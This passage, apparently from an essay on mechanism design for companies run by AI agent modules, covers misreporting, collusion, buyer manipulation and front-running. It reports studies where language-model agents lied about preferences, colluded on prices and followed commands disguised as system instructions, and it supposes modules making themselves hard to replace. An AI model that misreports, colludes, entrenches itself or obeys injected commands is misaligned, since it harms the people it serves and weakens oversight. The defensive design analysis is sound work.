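The chief executive then has to offer the weak division's manager an incentive to stay. A cash payment would use money that the chief executive could spend on other things, while the investment budget has to go to one division or another anyway. So the chief executive offers extra investment instead of cash, and the strong division subsidizes the weak one.

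The evidence available in 2000 mostly supported this more pessimistic view. Scharfstein (1998), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, studied 165 diversified conglomerates and found that their divisions' investment hardly responded to the opportunities in their industries. It responded more when top managers owned a larger share of the company. By 1994, 53 of the conglomerates were still independent and diversified. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions to focus on one business, and they then invested more like specialized firms.

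Scharfstein and Stein recount a dispute over measurement. Judith Chevalier objected that a conglomerate's division may differ from a specialized firm in ways that researchers can't see, so comparing the two could be misleading. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein answered by following the same divisions before and after they left their conglomerates. The divisions' investment responded much less to opportunities before they left. This is a better test, although companies choose which divisions to let go and when.

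An orchestrator could make the same mistake if its own reward isn't tied to the system's output. If its developers trained it to keep complaints low, for example, it might give processors to the modules that complain most. A module could also make itself hard to replace by keeping its notes in a format no other module can use. The company can guard against this by requiring a standard format and occasionally giving a module's job to a substitute.

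### Misreporting

Some allocation rules reward false reports. Mirage's users, for instance, split their requests to exploit the way the auction ranked bids. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested how language models respond to such rules when no money is involved. Five agents each ranked five possible partners, such as employers or schools, and a rule used the rankings to match agents with partners. Each agent knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a lie that would get it a better partner.

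One of the rules, the Boston mechanism, makes first-choice assignments final. Suppose modules A and B both want a fast machine most, and B has priority on it. Module C most wants a medium machine, but A has priority over C on that one. If everyone reports truthfully, B gets the fast machine, C gets the medium one, and A is left with a slow one. A can get the medium machine instead by falsely listing it first.

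Deferred acceptance removes this reason to lie by keeping every assignment provisional until the end. After losing the fast machine to B, A applies for the medium one and displaces C, so A gets the same machine by telling the truth as it would by lying.

The models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded to these differences:

| Rule | Can lying pay? | Truthful reports by models | Truthful reports by people in other studies |
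|---|---|---|---|
| Random order: each agent picks in turn | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |

The figures for the two versions of deferred acceptance are averages over two sets of preferences. Under the Boston mechanism, the models frequently misreported their preferences, and this often got them better partners at other agents' expense.

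A rule also has to be easy to follow. Under a more complicated rule based on swapping priorities, participants never gain by lying, but Gemini typically reported truthfully only 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT was also less truthful when the same problem was described as a job market rather than as school admissions.

Hoshino and colleagues found that some agents named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. The agents' honesty may therefore depend partly on having read about these rules in training. A company that invents its own rule can't count on its modules having read about it, so it should test whether they find profitable lies before it uses the rule.

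Removing modules' incentive to lie has drawbacks for the company. For example, letting modules pick machines in random order is simple and hard to exploit, but a module with trivial work may pick first.

### Collusion

Two competing copies of a module should push the price of the component in the earlier example from $60 toward its cost of $20, but the copies may earn more by agreeing not to compete. If both charge $60, they sell 20 components and share a profit of $800.

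Either copy could undercut the other slightly and take almost the whole $800 once. If doing so ended the agreement and brought the price down to $20 for good, it would lose $400 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is then more profitable if, after each round, the chance of another is more than half. Modules that trade every minute easily meet that condition.

Language models can arrive at high prices without anyone asking them to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language-model agents repeatedly set prices for competing firms. Prices rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected the prices substantially. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing vending machines, Claude Opus 4.6 arranged common prices with its rivals.

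Collusion is easier when there are few sellers. In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), 20 language models bid for limited stock and resold it. Only a few steadily increased their capital, while many roughly broke even. If a company lets its losing modules go bankrupt, the few survivors may be able to easily watch and match one another's prices.

The company can make agreements harder to keep by hiding past bids, changing which modules compete, and using models from different developers. It can also add its own module that always bids at cost. Blocking messages between modules is less reliable, because two copies of one model may reach the same high price by reasoning the same way.

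### Manipulating buyers

A seller can also profit by influencing how a buyer chooses. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where language models shopped on behalf of customers and other models represented restaurants or building contractors. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, including invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about rivals, and commands disguised as system instructions.

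Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted it, although forceful disguised commands had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and disguised commands often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business. A company that uses a cheap model to compare offers may therefore lose more money than it saves.

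All the models had a weakness that sellers could exploit without deception. They chose the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third, which gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage in most cases. A seller would gain more by replying a second earlier than by doing better work. When several sellers invest in speed for this reason, they are in a contest like Tullock's.

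Extra options made the buyers' choices worse. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. A seller might exploit this by flooding a buyer with poor offers.

These are 2025 models, and the agents had no chance to learn from earlier purchases. The company can also remove the advantage of speed without waiting for better models, by collecting all the offers until a deadline, shuffling them, and showing them to the buyer together. Accepting only a price and a few standard facts would block most persuasive text as well, but the buyer would lose useful details that don't fit the form.

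### Controlling the order of trades

The module that decides which trade happens first can profit from that power. On the Ethereum blockchain, whoever assembles the next block of transactions chooses their order and can see many of them in advance.

Many Ethereum exchanges set prices with a formula that keeps the product of two holdings constant. A company could sell processor time in the same way, from a pool that starts with 100 hours and 1,000 tokens. The product is 100,000, so after a module buys 10 hours, the pool must hold about 1,111 tokens alongside the remaining 90 hours. The module therefore pays about 111 tokens.

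Now suppose the scheduler sees this order coming and trades around it:

| Trade | Hours left in pool | Tokens in pool | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler buys 10 hours | 90 | 1,111 | Scheduler pays 111 |
| Module buys 10 hours | 80 | 1,250 | Module pays 139 |
| Scheduler sells 10 hours | 90 | 1,111 | Scheduler receives 139 |

The scheduler makes 28 tokens without using or supplying any processor time, and the module pays exactly that much more.

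On Ethereum, specialized firms assemble most blocks and bid to have their block chosen. The bidding passes much of the profit to the network's operators, but it doesn't compensate the traders who paid too much.

A company can solve the problem more directly by collecting orders for a minute and filling them all at one price, so that their sequence within that minute has no effect. The orders must stay sealed until the minute ends, or the scheduler could still use the information in them to place its own. A company that owns the scheduler can simply forbid it to hold tokens. Ethereum's traders can't do this because strangers run the network.

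### Two limits on better rules

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no trading rules can secure every worthwhile trade when a buyer and a seller each privately know how much they value the item, can refuse to trade, and receive no outside subsidy. The theorem applies when their possible values overlap, so that neither can be sure a trade is worthwhile. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that some loss is then inevitable, whatever bargaining procedure the two sides use.

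Suppose a module's cost of doing a job and a buyer's value for it are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12 tokens. The module and the buyer submit sealed offers and, if the buyer's is at least as high as the module's, trade at the price halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, a module with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 3, and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1. If the cost is 5 and the value is 7, the module asks for 6.33 and the buyer offers 5.67, so they don't trade, although a trade would create 2 tokens of value.

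They trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 3. On average, they get 84 percent of the possible gains, and no other voluntary scheme without a subsidy can do better in this case.

A subsidy would solve the problem if both sides acted independently. The company could charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Both would then do best by telling the truth, and the subsidy would average 2 tokens per meeting. But the two modules could cooperate and report a cost of 0 and a value of 12. The buyer would pay nothing, the seller would receive 12, and they could repeat this as often as the company let them meet.

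Second-price auctions have the same weakness. Suppose an hour is worth 9 to module A, 6 to B and 3 to C, as in the first auction example. A can pay B 1 token to stay out, which lowers the price from 6 to 3. B would gain nothing by breaking the agreement, because it could outbid A only at a loss. Under a first-price rule, A would benefit from the agreement only if it bid low, say 3.10. B could then bid 3.20 and gain 2.80, so A can't rely on B to stay out.

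The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which DALA used to auction the right to speak, can fail more badly. Suppose a training module needs two processors for a job worth 10, while two testing modules need one each for jobs worth 2. Honest bids give both processors to the training module. If the testing modules each bid 10 instead, they win with a total of 20. Each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the others, as measured by their bids. That loss is zero, because the others' winning bids total 10 whether or not it takes part. Both testing modules therefore pay nothing, and the value of the work done falls from 10 to 4.

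A single module could do the same with two accounts. The company can link accounts to their owners, and a minimum price would make the trick less profitable. A first-price rule would make the two testing modules pay what they bid, but it would bring back bid shading.

### What command leaves to capture

An orchestrator that assigns work by instruction has no prices for modules to fix and no token trades for a scheduler to exploit. It still has to learn which jobs are urgent and what resources they will need, so modules can misreport this information or lobby for better treatment. If the orchestrator is a language model that reads their requests, modules can also try the tricks that worked on the shopping agents.

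Suppose ten modules compete for 100 processor-hours, and the orchestrator divides them according to how good a case each module makes. If Tullock's model applies, the modules waste 90 hours. If a fixed rule assigns 80 of the hours and the orchestrator divides only the other 20 this way, the modules waste 18.

An auction gives the same result if the modules compete this way for the tokens that buy those hours. So the company can't stop lobbying just by introducing a market. It has to set most of the budgets by a rule that the modules can't change by arguing. The market's advantage is that a module with a fixed budget can save tokens for an urgent job without persuading anyone that the job is urgent.

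Milgrom and Roberts trace the costs of trading to bargaining. In one of their examples, a buyer and a seller each demand a share of a dollar, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than a dollar. Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, including one where both demand the whole dollar. Adding a second seller nearly always prevents this waste, and the buyer gets all the gain.

Traders may also spend too much on finding out what something is worth. The diamond company De Beers avoided this by sorting rough stones into boxes and offering each invited buyer one box at a fixed price. Buyers could inspect the stones but not haggle, and De Beers stopped inviting those who refused a box. This gave buyers less reason to examine stones just for a bargaining advantage. A company could similarly sell processor time in standard blocks at posted prices, so modules don't spend tokens studying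 small differences between machines.

Letting language models negotiate freely seems the worst option. Hoshino and colleagues also tried this, and checked whether any two agents would both have preferred each other to the partners they got. In every setting, at most 60 percent of trials had no such pair when conversation partners were assigned at random, compared with at least 86 percent under deferred acceptance. Agents that chose their own conversation partners did better than those assigned at random, but their results varied widely. Deferred acceptance uses no prices, and the center makes the final assignment, but the center follows a fixed procedure, so agents have nothing to lobby for.

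Directing a company's own modules by fixed rules probably gives them the least opportunity for rent-seeking, as long as the company can check their reports. It can examine their logs, rerun their jobs and replace modules that report falsely. Outside firms' modules have private costs that the company can't check this way, so a sealed auction is likely to be safer there, provided the bidders are independent, because a firm that exaggerates its costs risks losing the work to a rival.
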